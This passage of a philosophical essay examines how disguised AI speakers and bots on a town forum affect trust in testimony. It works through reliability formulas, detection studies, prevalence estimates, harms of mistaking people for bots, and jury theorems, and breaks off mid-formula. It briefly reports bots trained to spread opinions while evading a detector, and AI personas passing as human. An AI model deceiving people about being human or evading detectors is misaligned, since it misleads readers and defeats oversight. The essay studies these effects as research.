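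Someone who does know about bots faces a sceptical threat, because they may fail to believe true things. The resident might dismiss a real neighbour's accurate warning as the work of a bot, especially if the warning is unwelcome. This makes it hard to alert people to fake accounts without making them too suspicious. Harris cites Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran invented American personas around the 2016 election. One study suggested that its trolls interacted mainly with small numbers of highly partisan voters. News reports about the trolls reached far more people, and Harris thinks these reports plausibly affected people's trust in what they read online.

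The epistemic threat can weaken the resident's warrant for a belief even when the belief is true. A profile that describes its owner as a nurse on Mill Road is normally good evidence that a local nurse wrote the post. Once operators can easily invent such profiles, all of them become weaker evidence, including the real nurse's. Harris compares this to mimicry in nature. When harmless snakes evolve the markings of venomous ones, the markings become a less reliable sign of venom.

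### The room full of liars

Harris explains the epistemic threat with a case that philosophers of testimony have often discussed. One honest, well-informed speaker is in a room full of liars. A visitor who knows nothing about the liars happens to ask the honest speaker whether the tap water is safe, and is truthfully told that it is. Harris thinks the visitor arguably does not know that the water is safe, because they could easily have asked a liar and believed the opposite.

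Harris uses "warrant" to mean whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, which is more demanding than rationality. The visitor's belief may well be rational, since they have no reason to doubt the speaker. But if somebody tells the visitor about the liars, the visitor has a defeater and needs some way to tell the honest speaker from the others before they can rationally believe the answer. Most people who use online forums have heard of bots, so they are closer to the warned visitor.

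Philosophers disagree about why the unwarned visitor lacks knowledge, and Harris does not choose between their explanations. One explanation, which he credits to Goldberg, is that the visitor's belief is unsafe. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* applies the same idea to online video, where we could easily have formed the same belief by watching a deepfake. On this view, it matters how the visitor found the speaker. Their belief is unsafe if they picked someone at random, but if they went straight to a friend they have known for years, the number of liars nearby makes little difference.

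Another explanation, which Harris credits to Graham, is that the honest speaker's statement does not carry information in that room. Roughly, a statement carries the information that the water is safe if, in those circumstances, nobody would have made it unless the water was safe. It is unclear which statement this test should apply to. The honest speaker would not have called unsafe water safe, so that speaker's statement seems to carry the information. But the visitor knows only that somebody in the room called the water safe, and in a room full of liars that could happen even if the water were unsafe.

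We can also treat information as a matter of degree. Suppose a human poster would call the water unsafe 90% of the time if it is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a post calling the water unsafe is good evidence that it is. Now suppose half of all posts come from disguised AI speakers that always call the water unsafe. A post of unknown origin will then call it unsafe 95% of the time if it is unsafe and 55% of the time if it is safe, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. Even an honest neighbour's post is weak evidence for a reader who cannot tell it from the AI posts.

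Another explanation is that knowing something requires being able to rule out the relevant alternatives. Normally, the possibility that a speaker is a liar is too remote to matter, but in a room full of liars it is relevant, and a visitor cannot rule it out. In *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment*, Blake-Turner (2020) argues that fake news threatens knowledge by making alternatives salient, and thereby relevant.

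The safety and salience explanations give the same result for the room but can give different results for the forum. If bots have overrun the forum and the resident has never heard of bots, a true belief from an honest post is unsafe, even though no alternative is salient to the resident. If instead the forum has no bots but the resident has just read a newspaper article about them, the belief is safe and the alternative is salient. It would be strange if a newspaper article could destroy the resident's knowledge when nothing on the forum had changed. Still, the article may give the resident a reason for doubt, which can make it rational to become less confident even though all the posts are genuine.

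Fakes may do less damage than they seem to. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) uses a model of animal signalling to reply to Don Fallis, who had argued that deepfakes threaten what we can learn from video. The paper accepts that deepfakes may make false positives more likely, but argues that the threat might still be negligible. Predators, for instance, can benefit from avoiding warning colours even though some harmless animals have them. Whether the threat is also negligible for forum posts depends on how many of them are fake and how often the fake ones are false.

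### Which environment counts

The limits of the resident's environment are less clear than those of the room, which has walls. The environment could be the post alone, the discussion about water, the forum, or the whole internet. If it is the whole internet, then bots on distant websites could prevent the resident from learning anything on a forum whose members have all proved where they live. If it is only the post, then an honest post always gives knowledge, and by the same reasoning the liars in the room would not matter.

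A reasonable environment lies between these extremes. It should include the posts that could easily have reached the resident in the same way and that the resident could not have distinguished from this one. Usually that means the forum, or the part of it that deals with the subject. An operator who wants to frighten people about water will put fake accounts in the discussion about water, so the resident cannot assume that this discussion has as few of them as the one about bin collections.

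Warrant for believing a speaker may depend on how likely fakes are to appear, as well as on how many there are now. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, compares three accounts of when fakes compromise warrant and favours the one based on an environment's propensity to contain fakes. On this view, a forum that lets anyone join under any name could be a poor environment even in a week when every post is genuine, while one that checks members' addresses could be a good one.

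### The reliability of an unsorted post

Once we have chosen an environment, we can work out how far to trust a post from it. Let *s* be the share of posts by disguised AI speakers, *h* the share of human posts that are true, and *a* the share of the AI speakers' posts that are true. If the resident cannot tell the two kinds of post apart, the probability that a given post is true is

(1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*.

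Suppose 90% of human posts are true but only 30% of AI speakers' posts are. If AI speakers write a fifth of the posts, a post of unknown authorship has a 78% chance of being true. If they write half, the chance is 60%. It falls below 50% only if they write more than two-thirds of the posts.

Under the formula, AI speakers change reliability by *s*(*a* − *h*), which is negative only if they are less accurate than the humans. If AI speakers write half of all posts and 95% of their posts are true, reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.925. So the possibility that a machine wrote a post becomes a defeater when the resident has reason to think that disguised machines are less accurate than people on this subject, but it is not one by itself.

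The resident will often have such a reason, because an operator who hides behind an invented identity has no reputation at stake. But the operator's motives could be harmless. A water engineer who thinks people ignore labelled bots might have a bot post accurate test results under an invented name. The resident would then have a true belief about the water despite being mistaken about who was speaking.

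The values of *h* and *a* should come from posts about water, because a fake account can be accurate on every subject except the one its operator cares about.

### What detection adds

A reader who can recognise some of the AI posts can end up with more reliable posts than the forum's average. Suppose a forum has 50 human posts and 50 AI posts, and that 90% of the human posts and 30% of the AI posts are true, as before. If a reader rejects 70% of the AI posts and mistakenly rejects 10% of the human ones, 45 human posts and 15 AI posts remain. On average, 40.5 of those human posts and 4.5 of those AI posts will be true, so the reliability of the accepted posts is 45 out of 60, or 0.75, compared with 0.60 for all the posts.

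In general, if the reader catches a share *d* of the AI posts and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the human ones, the reliability of the accepted posts is

((1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)*h* + *s*(1 − *d*)*a*) / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *f*) + *s*(1 − *d*)).

If the reader is only guessing, *d* equals *f* and the formula reduces to the original one. A reader who rejects posts by tossing a coin keeps half of them, and those are no more reliable than the full set.

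How much the reader gains also depends on how common AI posts are. If disguised AI speakers write only 3% of posts, the same reader raises reliability from 0.88 to 0.89, and more than four-fifths of the posts they reject are by people. If AI posts are 95% true and as common as human posts, rejecting them lowers reliability from 0.925 to about 0.91.

These calculations assume that the reader's mistakes are unrelated to whether a post is true. A reader who mostly catches the clumsiest lies will gain more than calculated, while one who accepts convincing lies and rejects awkwardly worded truths will gain less.

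### How well people recognise AI speakers

Most people do little better than chance at telling from the text alone whether AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or AI had written a self-description, and were right 50–52% of the time. In other research, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. But people who use language models every day for their own writing recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the features that gave it away.

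Machine-written news is also hard to recognise. Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) rated how likely news texts were to be machine-written, and their ratings for human and machine texts did not differ significantly. This was true even for text from models with seven billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a home computer. Participants improved over their first 15 to 20 judgements, but after about 30 they became less accurate and increasingly called everything fake. Someone who looks for bots throughout a long discussion may therefore get worse at spotting them.

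Knowing the subject may not help much either. One study in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) found that university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. A forum reader with the same success rates would raise reliability from 0.60 to 0.66 if half the posts were AI-written.

People can learn more about whether a speaker is human from a conversation, unless the AI system is told to act like a particular kind of person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) later analysed 557 pairs of conversations from this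 line of research. The human judges had been right 68.5% of the time when the AI system had no persona, but only 39.9% of the time when it had one.

A reader who does worse than chance at telling human posts from AI posts would be better off not trying. If half the posts are artificial, rejecting 60% of the human posts and 40% of the AI posts lowers the reliability of the posts the reader accepts from 0.60 to 0.54. The judges in these experiments also had advantages over the resident, because they knew that one of the two speakers was a machine and they could question both. Today's models are more capable than GPT-4.5, which dates from early 2025, so people might now do even worse, unless they have become better at recognising machine writing.

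Knowing someone personally may not be enough to tell whether they or an AI system wrote a message. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of private messages to build a system that imitated one of the researchers. Friends and colleagues of the researcher then chatted with two participants and judged which was the researcher. When the system competed with a human friend imitating the researcher, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the actual researcher, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but a study this small could have missed a moderate ability to tell them apart.

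Hearing a voice may help people tell whether a speaker is human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time, so a resident who doubts a post might learn something by asking its author to talk on the phone.

On a forum, people can also look at how an account behaves. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a mock social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. Each day, participants reported the accounts they suspected of being bots. The researchers scored these reports using F1, which combines the share of reported accounts that were bots with the share of bots that were reported, and has a maximum of 1.

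The 86 active participants scored about 0.45. If the score covered all 305 accounts, someone who reported every account as a bot would have scored 0.42. Participants aged 35 and over did better than younger ones, and native English speakers did much better than others, but some of these groups were small. Combining people's reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than either alone, which suggests people notice some things the detectors miss.

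### What software can detect

Software is better than people at recognising AI text. On Hager and colleagues' pairs of conversations, the commercial detector GPTZero picked out the human one 89.4% of the time, compared with 77.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.6% for the human judges. Unlike Claude and the human judges, GPTZero did about as well when the AI system had a persona. But choosing between two conversations is easier than judging one, since the detector only has to pick the one that looks more human. When classifying each conversation separately, GPTZero was right 77.4% of the time. The resident's task is more like classifying single conversations, because the posts do not come in pairs with exactly one human author.

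A detector's verdict can also be hard to interpret. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks what it means when a detector labels a student's essay "98% AI-generated". It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. Schnell also describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. Of these essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

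Detectors have improved since then. The company Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.01% for one of its detectors. But accuracy still varies with the kind of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a detector called Binoculars for English. They found that it caught only 15% of the AI text in a test that covered other languages.

Many forum posts are too short for an AI detector to test. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) left out posts of under 50 words because they give a detector too little text to work with. A post such as "My water came out brown this morning", which has seven words, would be left out.

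A more basic problem is that text detectors look for machine-written text, not disguised speakers. If a neighbour has tested her own tap and asks a chatbot to tidy up her post, a detector may flag it, even though she is a real person who stands behind its claims. If a paid troll writes a false post by hand, the same detector will pass it. So even with a perfect text detector, the resident could not tell which posts came from fake persons.

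Authors also have good reasons to use AI openly or under their own names. Wu and colleagues studied 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors and compared each author's posts with one another. The more a post looked AI-written, the more reactions and comments it received, mainly because such posts were longer and contained fewer links. Authors who increased their use of AI also began posting more often. If this continues, AI-written text will become a weaker sign that a speaker is fake, because so many real people will be using AI.

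### How common disguised AI speakers are

Researchers have measured AI-written text much more thoroughly than AI speakers posing as humans. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million webpages from 2019 to 2026. After correcting for detectors' mistakes, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include those of small businesses and local organisations. A town forum is probably more like the least connected sites.

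Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In a Pew Research Center sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release, and around 1% on .edu and .gov sites in 2026. Both teams used the Open Pangram detector, but Visokay and colleagues combined it with another, corrected for errors and included other languages.

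The closest figures to the resident's situation come from social media. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports Pangram's analysis of over a million posts from April to June 2026, with these shares of fully AI-generated posts:

| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
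| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Reddit is the platform most like a town forum, and 98% of the sampled replies there were human-written. The sample was not random. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* explains that it came from posts that users of Pangram's browser extension had scrolled through and agreed to share. People who install an AI detector may read different things from everyone else, and Pangram sells detection software.

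*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), an independent study of 223,775 comments from 149 communities, also found little sign of a large increase in machine-written answers. After ChatGPT's release, machine-like comments did not increase faster in communities where people ask for information than in the others. This comparison would not detect an increase that affected all the communities equally.

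Estimates of fake accounts are rougher. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied over 200 million social media users across seven global events and found that about 20% were bots. That figure includes automated accounts that do not pretend to be people, and discussions of global events may attract more bots than discussions of a town's water supply. X does not publish its share of fake accounts, and Naughton (2026) notes in *'AI swarms' are mass-producing credible misinformation. Democracy may get stung* that independent estimates vary widely.

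Figures for internet traffic are even less useful for this purpose. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that bots accounted for 61.9% of requests in data from the internet company Cloudflare. Most programs that request webpages read them without posting anything, so this does not mean that machines write 61.9% of what people read. Rogelberg also reports that Digg, a link-sharing site, found spammers within hours of launching its new version, and shut down its app in March 2026 while it looked for a way to deal with the bots.

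Fake accounts are also easy to buy. In a test for a NATO-accredited research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*) bought likes, comments, shares and views for their own posts on seven platforms. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered this activity. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of them, up from 13% in the previous year's test. X had removed 82% and TikTok 4%. A fake account cost less than two euro cents on Instagram and X.

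No one appears to have measured the share of disguised AI speakers on small local forums, so the resident has to work with a range. If 90% of human posts and 30% of AI posts are true, reliability is 0.87 when disguised AI speakers write 5% of the posts and 0.60 when they write half. At these prices, one person with a grievance against the water company could lower the forum's reliability from 0.87 to 0.60 in an afternoon. The resident should therefore give more weight to who might want to mislead people about the water, and how easily they could join the forum, than to the average share of disguised AI speakers across the internet.

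## The costs of suspecting that speakers are machines

Since any of the ten posts could be fake, the resident might decide to disbelieve them all. Winokur (2022), in *Bots*, considers a rule of this kind, under which readers doubt, other things being equal, that a person wrote a post unless the platform has verified the author or they know the author offline. Someone who follows this rule will rarely be fooled by a disguised AI speaker, but they will also ignore most of the real people on the forum, including the neighbour whose water did come out brown.

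### Mistaking people for bots

Winokur calls mistaking a person's post for a bot's a "false bot judgement". In his main example, Tom, an American, has read that Russian operatives are using bots to make opinions look more or less popular than they are. He sees a post so partisan that he assumes it came from one of these bots, and he dismisses it. But the post was written by Brianna, who was sincere and competent.

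Brianna wanted to contribute to the discussion, but in Tom's case she has failed. Tom and the people he would have told lose whatever they could have learned from her. She can seldom correct a mistake like his, because people who scroll past a post rarely explain why. Even if Tom accused her openly, she might struggle to prove him wrong. Winokur suggests that she could point to her posting history, her detailed profile or her followers, or make a remark about Tom's profile that is too clever for a bot. But new users have little history and few followers, a detailed profile can expose its owner to impersonation, and today's chatbots can write such remarks.

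Mistaking people for bots also misleads readers about who holds a view. It hides genuine higher-order evidence, whereas fake accounts can create false evidence of this kind. If ten neighbours each post that they are worried, a resident who wrongly attributes nine of the posts to bots will think that only one neighbour is worried.

Winokur points out that people make these mistakes because they believe bots are everywhere, whether or not that is true. A platform could remove nearly all its bots and still have users who dismiss one another, unless it also convinced them that the bots were gone.

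### Whether the speaker suffers an injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, the local reductionist) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a hearer to give the speaker too little credibility. A white hearer commits this injustice if racial prejudice leads them to assume that a Black speaker is lying or confused.

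Winokur thinks that Brianna is harmed but probably does not suffer testimonial injustice. Tom has no prejudice against her, since he doesn't know that she is the author. He would also change his mind as soon as he learned that she was a person, whereas a prejudiced hearer already knows that the speaker is a person and discounts what they say anyway. Winokur compares Brianna to an actor who sees a fire behind the audience and shouts a warning, which the audience takes for a line in the play. Winokur allows that prejudice can play a part, for instance if Tom suspects a Russian bot because he dislikes Russians.

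Some people are much more likely than others to be mistaken for bots, which makes this argument less convincing. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 14 AI detectors correctly classified 96% of texts that people had written in English, but only 76% of texts that people had written in another language and a machine had translated. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a detector OpenAI built for its early model GPT-2 flagged Reddit posts from autism-centred communities more often than other posts. The researchers presumed that autistic people had written those posts, and newer detectors may behave differently. Platforms sometimes act on mistakes like these and remove legitimate users, whom *FATe of Bots* (2026) describes as false positives of bot detection.

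If readers keep taking a migrant for a bot because of her English, she meets the same obstacle wherever she posts, even though they may have nothing against migrants. Her situation is closer to testimonial injustice than Brianna's is, because much of the harm of that injustice comes from facing it repeatedly.

### What makes people suspect a machine

Morgenstern and colleagues examined 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors flagged text as AI-generated, along with 74 surveys of students in Vermont. Over 90% of the students thought they could at least sometimes recognise AI writing, but they disagreed about whether to look for flowery or plain language, and for mistakes or their absence. Students often took a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, while Wikipedia editors were suspicious of enthusiasm.

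Morgenstern and colleagues propose that people suspect AI when writing does not suit its setting. Students expect one another to have opinions, while encyclopedia editors expect articles to have none. A neighbour who reports her tap readings on a town forum in the style of a laboratory might therefore look like a machine because she was careful. The study did not test whether the suspicions were correct.

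Calling something AI can also be a way of criticising it. The students read an imaginary exchange in which one person said cutting off contact without explanation was never acceptable, another said it was sometimes more complicated, and the first replied, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as criticism of the second person's attitude, not as a claim about who wrote the words. Amazon reviewers seem to use the accusation in a similar way. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 36 of 863 critical reviews accused a book of being AI-written. Seven of the 36 gave no evidence, and two were about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Other accusations were better founded, such as those by readers who found no sign that the author existed.

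Even unfounded suspicion can damage a community. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites research suggesting that people trust one another less when they suspect automation, whether or not anyone has used AI.

### Dismissing unwelcome evidence

The philosopher Regina Rini argues that authoritarian governments plant some lies on social media intending people to discover them. Citizens of a democracy learn from one another through networks that no government controls. When they discover they have been passing on a foreign government's lies, they have less reason to trust those networks, even if nobody still believes the lies. They also gain a respectable excuse for dismissing whatever they would rather not hear. For example, a resident who supports the mayor can blame bots for complaints about the water.

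The mayor could supply the excuse in advance by announcing that bots are flooding the forum with stories about brown water. Residents who trust the mayor would then discount their neighbours' posts before reading them. Winokur treats this as what Endre Begby calls evidential preemption, in which a speaker tells an audience what opponents will say so that the audience will give it less weight.

People may reject a fake recording for reasons that have little to do with its being fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a Sudanese recording that investigators had found to be AI-generated. Distrust of the source appeared in 37% of the comments, while AI came up in only 10.3%. Many commenters were right to doubt the recording, but mostly did so because it clashed with their politics, and they could have rejected a real recording for the same reason.

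A liar's dividend is what a politician gains by calling true reports fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about insensitive or embarrassing remarks that one of four politicians had really made. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

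Among participants who read about the remarks, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21, compared with no response. Political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Among participants who watched the remarks on video, the statements made no significant difference in three of four comparisons.

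These statements were in effect warnings about fakes, attached to true reports. In the final experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% of those who saw one statement and 35% of those who saw the other. The earlier experiments measured belief less precisely and mostly found no significant change. A warning from a platform or a school might work differently, since neither would be trying to escape a scandal. But Schiff and colleagues cite concerns that awareness of deepfakes leads people to distrust authentic material too.

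It is less clear that politicians gain because people worry about fakes. Calling a story fake won politicians 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial, which they could always have issued. The statements also did not lower trust in the media compared with no response. The experiments ended the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they do not show how people react now that anyone can produce a convincing fake.

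### Levy's defence of default trust

*In Trust We Trust* (Levy, 2022) argues that academics should go on trusting one another by default, even after two notorious deceptions. In one, three authors sent 20 hoax papers to journals in fields such as gender studies, which accepted seven. In the other, the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin ran a Twitter account for an anonymous anthropology professor who did not exist. She then announced that the professor had died of COVID-19, and one geneticist who had believed in the professor said afterwards that "we should have known".

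Levy thinks the people who fell for these deceptions behaved responsibly. Like Hardwig, he points out that researchers cannot check most of what they rely on. They also monitor speakers without noticing, much as Elizabeth Fricker described. Levy objects to adding deliberate vigilance because signs of dishonesty are ambiguous, and anyone who looks for them will find them. For example, the professor's account used stock photographs, and McLaughlin sometimes answered questions addressed to it. This looks damning in hindsight, but a real academic hiding from her employer might have done the same. Levy concludes that people who try to become slightly less trusting are likely to end up distrustful.

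Levy expects extra vigilance to exclude more honest speakers than frauds, because most speakers in these networks are honest. On a forum with few AI posts, suspicion likewise excludes more people than machines. Levy adds that the losses would fall heavily on groups whose members already receive too little credibility.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a little extra vigilance turns into general distrust. Levy supports it with plausible examples and people's well-known tendency to notice evidence that confirms a suspicion, but not with an experiment on vigilance itself. The finding that the participants increasingly called news texts fake after about 30 judgements gives the claim some support.

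Levy thinks default trust is right for well-functioning networks only until fraud becomes so pervasive that trusting does more harm than good. He expects people's automatic vigilance to rise with the level of fraud, because they get feedback when someone exposes a deception. That may work in academia, where McLaughlin's story began to unravel almost as soon as she announced the death. It is less likely to work on the town forum, where nobody may ever find out that a bot wrote a post about the water.

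### When accepting a claim pays

A simple calculation shows how much fraud is too much. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *b* the benefit of accepting it if it is true, and *c* the cost of accepting it if it is false, both compared with ignoring the claim. The expected gain from accepting it is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is positive when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a post has a 78% chance of being true, accepting it pays as long as *c* is less than about 3.5 times *b*. At 60%, *c* must be less than 1.5 times *b*. Suppose again that 90% of human posts and 30% of AI posts are true, and that the resident cannot tell them apart. The share of AI posts that the resident can tolerate then depends on the cost of a mistake:

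| Cost of accepting a falsehood | Probability of truth must exceed | Share of AI posts must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to *b* | 50% | 67% |
| 2 times *b* | 67% | 39% |
| 5 times *b* | 83% | 11% |

If accepting a false post would do nine times as much harm as accepting a true one would do good, the resident should not accept an unchecked post even when every author is human. So no single level of fraud counts as pervasive for every decision. A forum can be reliable enough for choosing a plumber but not for deciding what a newborn should drink.

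The rule also treats warnings and reassurances differently. Believing a false warning about the water might mean buying bottled water for a week, while believing a true one might prevent an illness. If preventing the illness is worth ten times the price of the bottled water, a 10% chance that the warning is true is enough to act on. Believing a false reassurance might lead to illness, while believing a true one would save only the price of the bottled water, so the resident needs to be much surer before relying on a reassurance. An operator can exploit this difference by frightening people with warnings that are cheap to obey. If false warnings arrive every week, the resident should consider the cost of obeying all of them.

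The resident can often check the post by opening the laboratory report. If this takes time and effort worth *k* and settles the question, checking is better than accepting the post outright when *k* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*, and better than ignoring it when *k* is less than *pb*. When *p* is 60% and *b* and *c* are equal, checking is the best choice if *k* is less than 40% of *c*.

### Stakes, belief and fairness to speakers

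One objection is that stakes should affect what people do, not what they believe. Suppose two neighbours read the same ten posts about their tap water, and only one has a newborn. She has more reason to buy bottled water but no more evidence that the tap water is unsafe. The objection is sound if "accept" means "believe", so the rule is better read as being about action. Both neighbours can be 60% confident that the water is unsafe, while only the one with the newborn switches to bottled water.

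Some philosophers think that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs, a view known as moral encroachment. Winokur discusses Georgi Gardiner's example of Joan, who sees four young men in a Baltimore alley apparently exchanging money and packages, and concludes that they are selling drugs. Even if the statistics support her, defenders of moral encroachment say she needs better evidence because of the harm such beliefs do. Similarly, Tom might need more than statistics about bots before he concludes that Brianna is one. Winokur sees a difficulty with the comparison, because Joan knows the men are people she could wrong, whereas Tom is trying to work out whether there is a person at all.

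Winokur tentatively favours a rule of assuming that posters are human, other things being equal, to avoid harming those who are. He admits that people who follow it will waste some effort on bots. The rule is easier to defend if it governs conduct rather than belief. The resident can ask a poster which street they live on and read the answer with an open mind, while thinking the poster is quite likely a bot.

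Harm to speakers should therefore count when someone decides how to treat them, but not when someone estimates whether a claim is true. Brianna's interest in being heard does not make her post more accurate, and a resident who believed it out of consideration for her could give a baby unsafe water. But a moderator considering deleting her post, or a reader about to call her a bot in public, should consider how that could harm her if she is a real person. They should also consider whether she writes in a second language, because if so, she may have faced the accusation many times before.

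## When agreement among speakers counts as extra evidence

So far the resident has judged each post separately. But all ten posts make the same claim, and their agreement seems to be extra evidence. The resident may dismiss one careless neighbour's warning that the water is unsafe, but if ten careless neighbours give the same warning, it is hard to believe that they are all mistaken, unless something has led them all to make the same mistake.

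### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose each poster calls the water unsafe with probability 0.7 if it is unsafe and 0.3 if it is safe. A post calling the water unsafe then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the resident multiplies the odds that the water is unsafe by this ratio. If the resident started at even odds, one such post raises them to about 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%.

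If the posters are independent, the resident can multiply again for every further post. Two posts give a ratio of 5.4, three give 12.7, and ten give (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,784. A resident who at first saw a 1% chance that the water was unsafe would be 98% sure it was unsafe after ten posts. Each poster is wrong three times in ten, but ten independent posters would all call safe water unsafe only about six times in a million.

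Two speakers are independent here if, once we know whether the water is safe, learning what one said doesn't help us predict what the other said. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, points out that two students who each answer five-sixths of questions correctly must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Their agreement is no less valuable for arising because both are usually right, but it loses value if they also tend to make the same mistakes.

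### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result about the reliability of groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. It concerns a group that decides between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two assumptions:

1. Whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are.
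2. Every member has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half.

The theorem says that the probability of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows. For a group of *n*, this probability is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing which *k* members are right. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. These figures describe how well a group can expect to do before anyone votes, whereas the likelihood ratio tells the resident how much to learn from votes already cast.

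Even in a secret ballot, voters' judgments may not be independent. Voters who never speak to one another may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot courtroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes. Because of them, when one voter is wrong, the others are usually more likely to be wrong too.

We can try to restore the theorem's independence assumption by holding the common causes fixed. Suppose every poster has read the same leaflet about the water. Given the leaflet's contents, the posters' mistakes may be independent of one another. But if the leaflet is misleading, each poster may be right only 40% of the time. A majority vote among three posters is then right 35% of the time, and among eleven only 25%, so adding people makes the group less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this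 as a tension between the assumptions of independence and competence, since the facts we must hold fixed to make people independent include some that make them incompetent. It concludes that the idea of an infallible crowd is untenable, but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

### Three sources of dependence

In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish three ways reports can depend on one another. Two doctors may share evidence because they read the same test results. They may communicate, so that one already knows the other's diagnosis. Or they may share a background, such as the same training, and so misread different results in the same way. On the forum, posters might have read the same leaflet, copied earlier posts, or learned to use a testing kit from the same bad video. Posts from one AI model also share a background,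 even if nobody coordinates them.

All three can produce the same pattern of agreement, but they reduce the value of a report by different amounts. In Pilditch and colleagues' example of shared evidence, you think there is a 50% chance of a thunderstorm tomorrow. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and your friends relay them imperfectly. When Alex tells you to expect a storm, your confidence rises to 68%. When Jessie then says the same, it rises to 82% if the two friends saw separate forecasts and to 76% if they saw the same one.

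Jessie's report is still worth something in the shared case because it makes it less likely that Alex misread the forecast. If a hundred friends passed on the same forecast, you could be almost certain what it said, but your confidence in the storm could not exceed 80%, because that is how often the forecast is right. Similarly, neighbours who pass on one laboratory report about the water can make the resident sure of what the report said, but the resident's confidence in the result is still limited by the laboratory's accuracy.

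### Goldman's guru

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a layperson should do when experts disagree, and whether counting the experts on each side helps. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, which makes them exactly as reliable as the guru. Goldman argues that a hearer who knows how the followers form their opinions should still give the group no more weight than the guru alone.

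His proof splits the likelihood ratio in two. Let U be the claim that the water is unsafe, G the guru's statement that it is, and F a follower's statement that it is. Then

P(G and F | U) / P(G and F | not U) = [P(G | U) / P(G | not U)] × [P(F | G and U) / P(F | G and not U)].

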